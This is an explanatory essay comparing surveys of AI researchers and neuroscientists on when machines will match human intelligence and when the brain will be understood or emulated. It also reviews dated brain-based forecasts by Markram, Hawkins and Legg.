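# When will machines match human intelligence? What surveys of neuroscientists and AI researchers show

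## What a timeline survey asks and how its numbers are reported

An AI timeline is an estimate of when machines will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. Pollsters have gathered such estimates for more than half a century. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) list a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, taken by the AI researcher Donald Michie, as the earliest forerunner of their own survey. Neuroscientists have been asked a related question, when science will understand the brain, but less often and less systematically. An *optimistic timeline* predicts that such machines will arrive early, and a *pessimistic timeline* that they will arrive late. Both terms refer only to timing, so a person with an optimistic timeline can still expect a catastrophe.

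Survey answers range from a few years to several centuries. Some of that range reflects disagreement about the future, and some arises because pollsters have asked about different events and asked for different kinds of numbers.

### Three events that could come in any order

Understanding the brain, copying a brain and building a machine as capable as a person are separate events, and any of them could happen without the others.

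The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, central to perception, language and planning. A *working theory of the cortex* would explain what the cortex computes and how its circuits compute it, well enough to predict the results of experiments and to build systems based on the theory.

*Whole brain emulation* means running a detailed copy of one particular brain as software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe scanning a brain's structure in detail and using the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave essentially as the original would. They distinguish this from simulation, which reproduces only a system's outward results, while emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained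 on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if you ask it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that there was none.

So far, most of the progress has been in small animals. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, and models built on them have correctly predicted some of the circuitry for feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimeter. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

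A machine that does what people do, finally, need not resemble a brain at all. Only its performance counts.

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that building a brain emulation requires little understanding of the brain as a whole. Its builders would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They could run the resulting emulation and still not know why it thinks. In practice, emulation may require more understanding than this. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which biological details an emulation must include (glial cells, for instance, or the chemicals that modulate whole circuits). They also expect that in large brains researchers will be able to map far more structure than activity, and so will have to infer what neurons do from how they look, which requires some theory, though only at a local level.

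A theory of the cortex would not supply a scan of anyone's brain, and the machine it described might cost too much to build. Engineers built today's large language models, which write working software, without such a theory. They trained artificial neural networks, which borrow loosely from biology, on enormous quantities of text. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which lines of research might contribute most to machine intelligence, 42 percent of respondents selected algorithms from computational neuroscience and 29 percent selected whole brain emulation. Of the respondents from two conferences on general AI, 46 percent selected emulation, while none of the highly cited AI authors did.

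Even a perfect brain emulation might be too slow to do a person's job. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that an emulation could run at a different speed from the original. If a supercomputer took a year to emulate a day of thought, the result would excite neuroscientists but wouldn't replace any workers.

At least one poll has asked the questions separately, and its voters as a group expected us to understand the brain sooner than machines would match human intelligence. The poll was taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, and Müller and Bostrom obtained the results. About half of 89 voters expected that within 50 years we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Only 19 percent of 123 voters expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, and 41 percent said they never would.

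### What "human-level" means in three surveys

"Human-level" can mean that a machine matches an educated adult on each of the abilities psychologists test, that it can do people's jobs, or that it can do original science. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions in use. The surveys that matter most here define "human-level" by jobs and tasks.

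Müller and Bostrom avoided the term "human-level" because they found that it put some respondents off. They coined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert wrote back that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had also explained "most", which could mean most professions or the professions of most working people. A machine that could do only the few dozen jobs that employ most of the workforce would meet the second definition but not the first.

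The research group AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the group's 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In these surveys, HLMI is achieved when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury.

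A third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts rather than expertise in the subject. The institute asked the panel about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a loose term for AI about as capable as people across most mental work, and defined it using measurable conditions.

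| Survey | Milestone | Work covered | Human standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | Most professions | A typical human | No condition |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | Every task, physical work included | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labor |

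The AI Impacts definition is the hardest to satisfy, but the other two are not easy to rank against each other. A system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but could not wire a house would count as AGI for the panel but not as HLMI for Grace and colleagues. A system with middling competence at most professions, including plumbing, would satisfy Müller and Bostrom but miss the panel's 90th percentile. The panel's AGI must also be commercially available, so a model that a company keeps to itself does not count. The panelists forecast the year in which more than half of them will agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year it first exists.

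AI Impacts has also asked about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although the two sound almost the same, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.

Both AI Impacts questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." This matters because a capability can exist years before it spreads through the economy, and more years can pass before it visibly affects society. American factories took two to four decades to show the productivity gains from electricity. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

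### One respondent's three dates

Most surveys do not ask for a single year. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they thought there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that HLMI exists, and also let them answer "never". They told respondents to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so anyone who expected a world war had to set that expectation aside.

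Suppose a respondent in 2026 answers 2030, 2045 and 2090. The middle answer means the respondent thinks the machine is as likely to arrive by 2045 as to arrive later or never. It is not a prediction that the machine will arrive in that year. The outer answers show how unsure the respondent is, who sees a one in ten chance that the machine will arrive by 2030 and a one in ten chance that it will not have arrived by 2090.

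The three dates are points on a curve showing the probability that the machine will exist by each year. The curve rises 40 percentage points in the 15 years from 2030 to 2045, then flattens, taking another 45 years to rise the next 40. So the respondent thinks the machine is about three times as likely to arrive in any given year of the first period as in any given year of the second.

To fill in the years between, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of curves for waiting times. Each starts from zero at the moment of asking and can trail off far into the future, and two numbers, a shape and a scale, pick out one member. In the simplest case (shape 1) the probability of arrival within t years is

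P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

where m is the median wait, here 19 years. That gives 14 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2090, which is close to what the respondent said. Put another way, 2030, 2045 and 2090 are roughly the answers of someone who thinks that each year brings a 3.6 percent chance of the machine, so long as it has not come already.

The question above uses the *fixed-probabilities* form, in which the pollster names a probability and the respondent gives a year. A pollster can instead name a year and ask for the probability, which is the *fixed-years* form. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) contains both forms. In its fixed-years version, respondents estimate how likely HLMI is in 10, 20 and 40 years. On the simple curve, the invented respondent should answer about 31, 52 and 77 percent.

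In practice, people's answers differ between the two forms. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one form for the whole survey, and the fixed-years form produced later dates. In 2023, the wait for a 50 percent chance of HLMI was twice as long under that form as under the other. Some respondents also struggled with the format. The 2023 analysis dropped answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later years. The probability cannot fall over time, because a machine that arrives within 10 years has also arrived within 20.

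### From many answers to one figure

The main figure a survey reports is usually a *median forecast*, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, because a few extreme answers can distort the mean. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median for the 50 percent year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The form accepted any year from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could be thousands of years too late but only a few decades too early. A handful of very late answers raised the mean but had little effect on the median. Neither figure includes the people who ticked "never". Only 7 of 170 did so for the 50 percent year, but 28 did for the 90 percent year, so the published 90 percent median of 2075 leaves out the most pessimistic sixth of respondents.

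The *interquartile range* shows how much respondents disagree, which a median hides. If you put a hundred people's 50 percent years in order and drop the earliest 25 and the latest 25, the range is the span of the years that remain. The gap between one person's 10 and 90 percent years shows how unsure that person is. Everyone in a field could give 2045 as their 50 percent year and still be very unsure of it, or they could each be confident in a different year.

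The Forecasting Research Institute gives 2039, 2050 and 2065 as its experts' forecast for AGI. These are the years by which the forecast puts the chance of AGI at 25, 50 and 75 percent, though they are easily mistaken for the median and interquartile range of the experts' answers. The forecast assumes that the panel will come to agree that AGI exists before 2100, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. Without that condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls to about 40 percent, and the year when it reaches 50 percent is somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is only rough, because it treats the two medians as if they came from one person. Surveys also differ in how they pool many people's answers into one curve.

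A survey's *response rate* is the share of the people contacted who took part. Müller and Bostrom's survey had a response rate of 31 percent overall, but the rate was 65 percent among participants at the general AI conferences and 10 percent among members of the Greek AI association. As a result, the conference participants, a group committed to pursuing general AI, supplied 72 of the 170 responses. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15 percent. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues offered $50 and kept the invitation vague about the subject. Most of the groups they compared responded at similar rates.

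### Why ask AI researchers at all

The reason to ask researchers is that they know the technology and have watched it progress, and no established forecasting method works better. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". People who know how to train a network do not necessarily know how investment or regulation will change, and specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly. The respondents also disagree so widely that most of them must be some way off. Averaging many noisy guesses can still produce a fairly accurate estimate, but nobody can yet check whether it does here.

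The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have the forecasting skill that the researchers may lack. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this helps much, because skill at short-range questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event that could be decades away.

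## What neuroscientists say about when the brain will be understood

There appears to be no published poll of when neuroscientists expect a working theory of the cortex. The AI@50 vote was similar, but its voters were attending an AI conference, and the question was about the brain's basic operations in general. Neuroscientists have said in polls whether they think anyone will ever understand the brain, and how much of it they think they understand today. They have given calendar years only for whole brain emulation, which is a different achievement from a theory of the cortex.

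### What a theory of the cortex would have to explain

Anatomists worked out the general layout of the cortex about a century ago, but Marcus, Marblestone and Dean wrote in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that "its basic logic remains unknown".

*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), a longer companion document by the same three researchers, provisionally lists the operations a theory would have to explain. Some are modest, like gain control, which keeps a neuron's response within a useful range as its input varies in strength. Others include holding something in mind for a few seconds, putting events in order and routing information from one area to another. Neuroscientists have proposed more than one mechanism for several of these operations and have not yet been able to choose between them.

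Take what the researchers call variable binding. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a brain has to attach "dog" to the role of subject and "cat" to the role of object, and it has to be able to swap them in the next sentence. There are at least four models of how it might do this:

- Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, works as a pointer to another part where the word is stored. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, follow the pointer and open or close access to that store.
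- Each symbol is a stable pattern of activity in a network that spans many regions. The brain moves symbols between regions by switching some of the network's connections on and off.
- The firing of a group of neurons encodes a long list of numbers, a vector, for each role and each word. The wiring between groups multiplies the two, so that subject ⊗ dog gives one pattern and subject ⊗ cat gives another.
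- Neurons that stand for the role and neurons that stand for the word oscillate in step with each other.

All four models would let a person understand the sentence, so we cannot find out which is right by watching people understand sentences. The second model predicts particular kinds of neuron, including some that detect whether two symbols are equal. The third requires very precise connections, and nobody knows whether the brain has them. Marcus and colleagues called for experiments that could show which model is right. A theory of the cortex would have to answer this question and similar ones about the other operations. It would also have to explain how the cortex interacts with the basal ganglia, the thalamus (which relays signals from the senses) and the hippocampus (which helps to store memories), because the cortex does little of this work alone.

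### One circuit or many

How long it will take to understand the brain depends partly on whether the cortex repeats one computation or performs many different ones. In the 1950s the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered that the cortex is organized in columns, narrow groups of neurons that run down through its layers. He later proposed that the same basic circuit repeats across the whole cortex. On this view, a visual area and a language area run the same "canonical" computation and differ mainly in what they are connected to.

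Several groups have tried to describe the repeated circuit. Douglas and colleagues (1989), in *A Canonical Microcircuit for Neocortex*, argued that most of the excitation reaching a cortical neuron comes from other cortical neurons, with the thalamus supplying a smaller part. They also found that any input sets off a sequence of excitation and inhibition that lasts far longer than the delays at individual synapses. If so, the cortex can't rely on precise timing between single synaptic inputs. A rule like that would be part of a theory if it held in every area. Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025), in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, start from the observation that similar components and connection patterns recur across areas with different functions and across mammal species.

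The best-known evidence for uniformity comes from experiments by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur and collaborators, who rerouted visual input into an animal's auditory cortex, the part that normally handles sound. It learned to process visual stimuli. Marcus and colleagues argued that this doesn't show that any piece of cortex can do any job, because the experiments involved only primary sensory areas, which may well share a design for recognizing patterns. The rerouted cortex also kept some of its original properties, and the resulting vision had defects. Marcus and colleagues knew of no published report of anyone successfully rerouting vision into an area as different as the prefrontal cortex.

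They also listed measured differences between areas of the cortex. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have up to 23 times as many spines (the small bumps that receive most of their excitatory input) in the prefrontal cortex as in the primary visual areas. Neurons in the frontal cortex are more likely to connect back to one another. The mix of inhibitory cell types also differs sharply. One type makes up about 75 percent of these cells in the primary visual cortex, while another is the most common in the prefrontal cortex. They concluded that after nearly forty years of looking, nobody had established a canonical circuit, in anatomy or in function.

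I don't think that list settles it, and a supporter of uniformity could accept every item on it.

These could be variations on a common design, with more spines in one place and fewer inhibitory cells of a certain type in another. Marcus and colleagues accept that the overall template, meaning the shapes of neurons and their placement in layers, may hardly vary. They suspect that the differences lie in the "last mile" of wiring, where molecular tags could make similar-looking cells follow different rules for forming and changing synapses. The two sides can therefore agree on most of the anatomy but disagree about whether the local differences change what the circuit computes. Counting spines will not settle that disagreement.

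Marcus and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that deep learning networks, the nearest software equivalent of a uniform cortex, had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. That argument is weaker now that large language models do both. These models consist mostly of one layer design repeated dozens of times, with different learned values in each copy. They are only weak evidence about the cortex, because evolution may have found another solution, but it is no longer plausible that a uniform design could never be enough for reasoning and language.

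If Mountcastle was right, a theory of the cortex could come suddenly, because whoever worked out one area would understand most of the others too. If the cortex is a collection of different building blocks, researchers will work them out one at a time, and it would be hard to say in which year they had finished. Someone who holds the second view might reasonably refuse to give a date.

### A poll on the dispute that six people answered

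A poll could at least show which view most neuroscientists hold. One poll was sent to 135 invited speakers from two Society for Neuroscience conferences, Neuroscience 2019 and Global Connectome 2021, but only six (about 4 percent) replied.

The questionnaire had three pairs of opposing statements, and respondents were asked to pick the one in each pair that was closer to their beliefs. They favored, by three to one, the view that the cortex consists of different building blocks in each area over the view that it repeats a few simple structures. They also favored, by four to one, the view that the genome specifies only the location, extent and general connections of each area, and does not directly encode how each one processes information. One expert refused to choose in either of these pairs and left a comment instead.

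The last pair of options is the most relevant to timing. Respondents could say that understanding one area would give an almost complete picture of the neocortex, or that even a rough understanding would require studying every area in depth. All six chose the second.

Six out of six sounds like strong evidence, and under one assumption it is. Suppose the six were a random draw from the field, and that beforehand every level of support from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. The probability that a majority of the field agrees with them is then

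1 − (1/2)^7 ≈ 0.99

The same reasoning gives about an 81 percent chance that a majority favors different building blocks. But these six chose to answer, and nobody knows whether the 129 who did not answer share their views. If all 129 disagreed with the view the six held unanimously, only 4 percent of the list would hold it. The organizers did not consider the sample representative, and they eventually asked readers of an online forum to predict what a fuller survey would have found.

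### Neuroscientists who were asked how long it will take

The closest thing to a direct poll on dates is an informal one from 2009 by Shane Legg, an AI researcher who was then working with neuroscientists in London and later co-founded DeepMind. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he reported asking leading experts whether we would understand within ten years how the human brain does reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards which actions to repeat. They said yes, and that they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

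Legg did not say how many experts he had asked, and he reported no such answer about the cortex, which he called the "really tough nut to crack". He himself guessed in *The Teenies* (2010) that we probably still would not understand cortical function very well by 2020. It was easier to guess when reinforcement learning in the brain would be understood, because researchers already had a mathematical model that matched much of what they saw there and were arguing about which version of it was correct.

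Sixteen years later, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025) interviewed 12 people whom the London institute described as leading neuroscientists. The interviewers asked whether we will ever truly understand the brain, how we would know, and how long it might take, but none of the 12 named a year.

| Respondent | What understanding would involve | When |
|---|---|---|
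| Julia Harris | A point at which we could say we had understood the brain | Never |
| Mark Walton | Explaining human culture too, such as how great novels come about | Never |
| Botond Roska | Every cell, gene and protein, and their interactions at many scales | Never fully, though single-cell understanding of circuits may come one day |
| Megha Sehgal | How neurons compute, down to their branches, and how that relates to behavior | Not in Sehgal's lifetime |
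| Martin Munz | Reaching the point where further questions stop making sense | Never fully, and that point not in our lifetime |
| Emily Murphy | Depends on the purpose: we know enough about the brain stem to define death, but consciousness is another matter | Perhaps never |
| Peter Dayan | A model good enough for useful predictions and mostly effective treatments | Never completely, but perhaps enough to help psychiatry in the medium term |
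| Teresa Guillamón Vivancos | No definition | May be impossible |
| Pieter Goltstein | How all the levels of the brain interact | Never in every detail; basic principles are within reach |
| Arjun Bharioke | Correctly guessing what a neuron in a given circuit will do | No estimate |
| Ehud Ahissar | Enough to help build robots and help people with impairments | Practical understanding gradually, full understanding never |
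| Dileep George | Building systems as flexible as people and mapping them onto the brain's microcircuits | Hard to predict |

Seven of the 12 rule out a complete understanding, and most of the pessimism comes from the word "complete". Roska wants an account that reaches down to individual proteins. Dayan points out that even particle physicists, with an extraordinarily predictive model, don't claim to have finished. He would settle for a coarser description that answers most of his questions. The Centre filed Ahissar under "Eventually!", although he begins his answer by saying that it will take forever. Ahissar and Roska may agree about the facts. The physicist Dmitri Krioukov argued in *Brain theory* (2014) that research groups mean such different things by "how the brain works" that we can hardly expect them to agree on when they will know.

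Bharioke and George come closest to describing a working theory of the cortex. Bharioke complains that neuroscientists do not yet have even general rules for predicting what a given circuit of neurons will do, and says that replicating the brain would not count as understanding it. George wants to build something that matches the biology in detail, including the microcircuits of the cortex, so that its builders could run neurobiology experiments virtually. George declined to say how long this would take, partly for social reasons. Somebody would have to assemble a team with the right perspective and keep it on the problem for years, while its members could find quicker rewards elsewhere in the AI boom.

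The 12 interviews are useful for the reasons people gave, but they are weak evidence of how common each view is. Three of the 12 people work at the same institute in Basel, and one, Murphy, is at a law school.

### Optimism without a deadline

Larger surveys suggest that neuroscientists are more hopeful than these interviews might imply. For *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (2026), Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues emailed 280,225 researchers in April and May 2025 and analyzed answers from 2,657 of them. Respondents widely acknowledged that we understand little of the brain today, but they were generally optimistic that neuroscience would eventually explain human nature and mental disorders.

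Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked respondents what percentage of the brain we have managed to understand, on a scale from nothing at all to absolutely everything, and whether they agreed that "Advances in neuroscience will enable us to fully understand the human being". Neither item mentions a date. Someone could agree with the statement and expect the work to take three hundred years, so the respondents' optimism doesn't show when they expect that understanding. The response rate was also only 1.39 percent, and the sample leaned toward middle-aged men in Western countries.

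The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, asked researchers what the field should prioritize over the next ten years. Some suggested trying to understand intelligence and natural behavior, studying circuits more, and making more precise recordings. Just as many wanted a shift toward practical applications. About half thought neuroscience was becoming more fragmented. Fragmentation may make it harder to develop a single account of the cortex. The site's published questions do not include one about when researchers expect such an account.

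### Dates for emulating a worm, a mouse and a person

The survey that did collect years was mainly about memory. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) polled two groups between August and October 2024. The first group were researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the 273 with working email addresses, 33 replied (12.1 percent). The second group came from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 percent). Of the 312 respondents, 230 finished the questionnaire. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on emulation had no special reason to reply.

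Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of each species. The worm is *C. elegans*, which is about a millimeter long and has roughly 300 neurons. The medians were as follows.

| Species | 10 percent year | 50 percent year | 90 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
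| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

These figures are approximate because respondents had to round to the nearest year on a fixed list. The list runs in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumps to 2125, 2150 and 2200, and ends with "Never". Anyone whose estimate lay between about 2110 and 2137 would have picked 2125. The human 90 percent year of 2200 is the last date on the list, so it could stand for 2190 or 2400.

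None of these dates is for a theory of the cortex, and they don't limit when one could arrive, because a theory could come before or after an emulation.

The rest of the survey shows how much neuroscientists still don't know about what copying a brain would require. A prominent 2016 review had claimed a clear consensus that memories are stored in specific assemblies of synapses. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths. But respondents disagreed about which physical details a scan would need to capture. Most said that atomic-level features of molecules did not matter and that structures of around 500 nanometers did, but there was no clear answer for the scales in between. Memory researchers have no equivalent of the codon, the three letters of DNA that geneticists know specify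 one building block of a protein.

Respondents also split on whether a preserved brain holds enough information to recover any memories. The median probability was 41 percent, but answers clustered around 10 and 75 percent. The best predictor of a respondent's answer was what they thought other neuroscientists would say (a correlation of 0.76), which suggests that many overestimate how widely colleagues share their view. That is a reason to be careful with any one expert's report of what the field expects, including the reports Legg collected in 2009.

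An emulation could still bring a theory closer. Experimenters could change one feature of a digital brain at a time, rerun it and see whether its memories survived, which they cannot do with a living animal. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expect such tests to help show which features matter for memory. The median respondent thinks there is a 50% chance that these tests will be possible for the worm by about 2045.

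## Three dated forecasts tied to the brain: Markram, Hawkins and Legg

A few individuals have made bolder dated forecasts than the neuroscientists who answer surveys. The dates of three of these forecasts have now passed or are close, and each forecast was based on a different idea of how the brain would lead to intelligent machines. The neuroscientist Henry Markram set out to simulate a brain in full biological detail. Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before he turned to brain theory, was looking for the algorithm that the cortex runs. Shane Legg thought machine learning researchers would find a substitute for the cortex before neuroscientists could explain how the cortex works.

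### Markram and the ten-year brain

Markram launched the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland. His team planned to simulate a single column of rat cortex, then copy it thousands of times to make a whole neocortex, and add the rest of the brain later. The Kurzweil Library's *Mission to build a simulated brain begins* (2005), a summary of a New Scientist article, says the copying phase would take "at least a decade", which meant 2015 at the earliest, but gives no latest date.

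Markram soon became more definite. In a May 2006 talk covered by Boston University's *Mind over matter*, he said the rat column would take up to two more years. Lehrer (2008) reported in *Out of the Blue* that the column was running and that Markram expected a whole rat brain within two years. A human brain would follow in ten years or less if computers kept getting faster at the same pace and used less energy. According to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted, Markram told the TED Global conference in Oxford in July 2009 that "we can do it in 10 years" and that, if it worked, his team would send a hologram to TED to talk.

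| Date of forecast | What Markram's team would have | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | A complete neocortex, then the rest of the brain | 2015 at the earliest | No simulated human neocortex when the project ended in 2024 |
| May 2006 | One column of rat cortex | Mid-2008 | Running by March 2008 |
| March 2008 | A whole rat brain | 2010 | Missed |
| March 2008 | A whole human brain | 2018 | Missed |
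| July 2009 | A whole human brain | 2019 | Missed |

The forecast that came true was for the next step of work already under way. The others depended on the remaining work being similar, an assumption that was understandable in Markram's case given his team's progress. The team divided each virtual neuron into about 400 compartments and calculated the activity in every one. A neuron's behavior depends on its ion channels, proteins that open and close to let electric charge through the membrane. Published measurements of these channels contradicted each other, so the team had a robot take new ones, day and night, from hamster cells engineered to make one type of channel at a time. Markram said the robot redid 30 years of research in six months.

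The team then assembled 10,000 neurons with about 30 million connections and fed in the kind of electrical signals a young rat's cortex would receive. Groups of cells began to fire in close synchrony, which nobody had programmed them to do. Markram concluded that the method worked and that only computing power limited it.

Even on that view, ten years was too short. The Blue Brain computer performed 22.8 trillion operations per second, which Lehrer describes as just enough for one column. By Lehrer's count a human brain has 100 billion neurons, ten million times as many as the column. If the work grows in proportion, a human brain needs

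22.8 × 10^12 × 10^7 ≈ 2.3 × 10^20 operations per second.

Legg forecast in 2009 that the fastest supercomputers would reach about 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 shortly before 2030. Even by this optimistic estimate of computing power, Markram's date was about a decade early, unless his team found a way to simplify the neurons.

Markram had expected a whole rat brain by 2010. In 2015, his team published a reconstruction of about 31,000 neurons of rat cortex. EPFL's *Blue Brain Project* calls the mission complete, on the grounds that the team developed all the main algorithms needed to build biologically faithful digital copies of the brain. Those algorithms contribute to the tools of neuroscience, but in Oxford Markram had promised the brain itself. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped start in 2013, ended in 2023. It produced brain atlases and shared research software,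 but no simulated human brain.

### Why the simulation did not become a theory

Markram expected to understand the brain by building a model of it. "I wanted to model the brain because we didn't understand it," he told Lehrer. Most computational neuroscientists start from something the brain does, such as recognizing objects, and look for a program that does the same. Markram objected that a hundred of them would produce a hundred different models, and the rival models of variable binding support his point.

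Starting from the biology avoids this problem but creates another. Markram's team checked the column by comparing its electrical behavior with recordings from living rats. A good match means that the parts are probably right, but it doesn't show what the synchronized firing is for. The team also couldn't check whether the column was computing the right answer, because nobody knew what that was. Markram seems to have seen this. He wanted to put the finished rat brain into a robot, and said that if the robot just bumped into walls, "we've got a problem". But that test needed a whole brain and a body, and until then he had only a simulated slice of tissue that behaved like a real one.

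Blue Brain's method also differs from emulating a particular brain. EPFL's algorithms fill each region with cells according to the densities and distributions found there, so the result would be a typical brain, without anything an individual animal had learned. It might have had to learn as a child does before it could do anything worth explaining.

Terry Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, said early on that Blue Brain was "bound to fail" because the mind was still too mysterious to model. In 2008 Lehrer concluded, prematurely, that the skeptics had mostly been wrong. They had doubted that the mind could be modeled, and the evidence against them was a model of a single cortical column.

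Researchers disagreed about what would count as success. In November 2009, four months after Markram's talk, the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a program that simulated a cat brain, and the work won a major computing prize. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* reports that Markram challenged the claim in an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer. Someone using simple enough neurons could also have announced a simulated human brain by 2019, and Markram would presumably have disputed that claim too.

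### Hawkins and the five-year cortex

Hawkins founded a neuroscience institute in 2002 and the company Numenta in 2005 to figure out how the neocortex works. In December 2014 he spoke at a Silicon Valley event about reverse engineering it, which he thought was the fastest way to build intelligent machines. "We're going to finish this off in less than five years, I believe," he said, which set a deadline of December 2019. The investor Steve Jurvetson, who spoke at the same event, quoted the remark from the trade paper EE Times in a blog post (Jurvetson, in *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*).

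Hawkins had reasons to think he was close. His first book, *On Intelligence* (2004), proposed a *memory-prediction* theory, in which the cortex stores a model of the world and uses it to predict what we will sense next. We notice these predictions only when one fails, as when a familiar coffee cup has a new chip.

He later proposed how single neurons might make predictions. More than 90 percent of a cortical neuron's synapses are too far from the cell body to make the cell fire. Hawkins argued that these distant synapses recognize patterns. If 10 to 40 neighboring synapses on one branch become active together, they raise the cell's voltage slightly without firing it. If the expected input then arrives, the prepared cell fires slightly before its neighbors and inhibits them. An expected event therefore activates far fewer cells than a surprise, as experimenters see in the cortex.

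In a later book, Hawkins explains what the predictions are about with his *Thousand Brains* theory. He accepts Vernon Mountcastle's idea that the neocortex repeats one circuit, the column, and estimates that humans have about 150,000 of them. In his theory, each column learns models of whole objects by tracking where its input comes from. To learn a cup with one fingertip, a column has to combine what the finger feels with where the finger is on the cup. For this it needs a *reference frame*, a kind of map attached to the cup.

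Hawkins based his proposed mechanism on grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position in a room. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, a 2019 post about a podcast interview with him, illustrates the principle with three rings of 9, 10 and 11 cells, each with one active cell. Every step to the right moves the activity one place around each ring. The combination repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps, so 30 cells can label 990 positions. Hawkins suggested that cortical columns use the same method for objects such as cups, and that "displacement cells" store the offset between one map and another, such as that between a mug and the picture printed on it.

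Each column receives input from only part of the cup. When you grasp it, the columns for your fingers each produce a guess about the object, and long-range connections let them settle on the guess that fits all their input. Hawkins calls this voting. He thinks it means the brain needs no central place to put its model together, and he extends the scheme to abstract thought, treating algebra as a kind of movement through a reference frame.

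By 2019, with the five years almost up, Hawkins was saying that he had the right framework and that the hard part was done, though some details remained. He said AI researchers could build machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years if they took up his ideas. This newer forecast is hard to prove wrong because it runs to 2039 and depends on researchers adopting his ideas, which most have not done.

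On The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, recorded in 2025, Hawkins said his team had specific proposals for what many of the cell layers do and how they work together, something very few neuroscientists attempt. Clay's group had turned the column into open-source software called a learning module, which people can connect to a camera, a touch sensor or another module.

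So Hawkins can answer that a framework now exists, that it is more detailed than most, and that people are building from it. But a working theory must also predict experimental results, and there the framework fell short of the claim to "finish this off." The 2019 post mentions some evidence for grid cells in the neocortex, but displacement cells and Hawkins's mechanism for short-term memory were only proposals.

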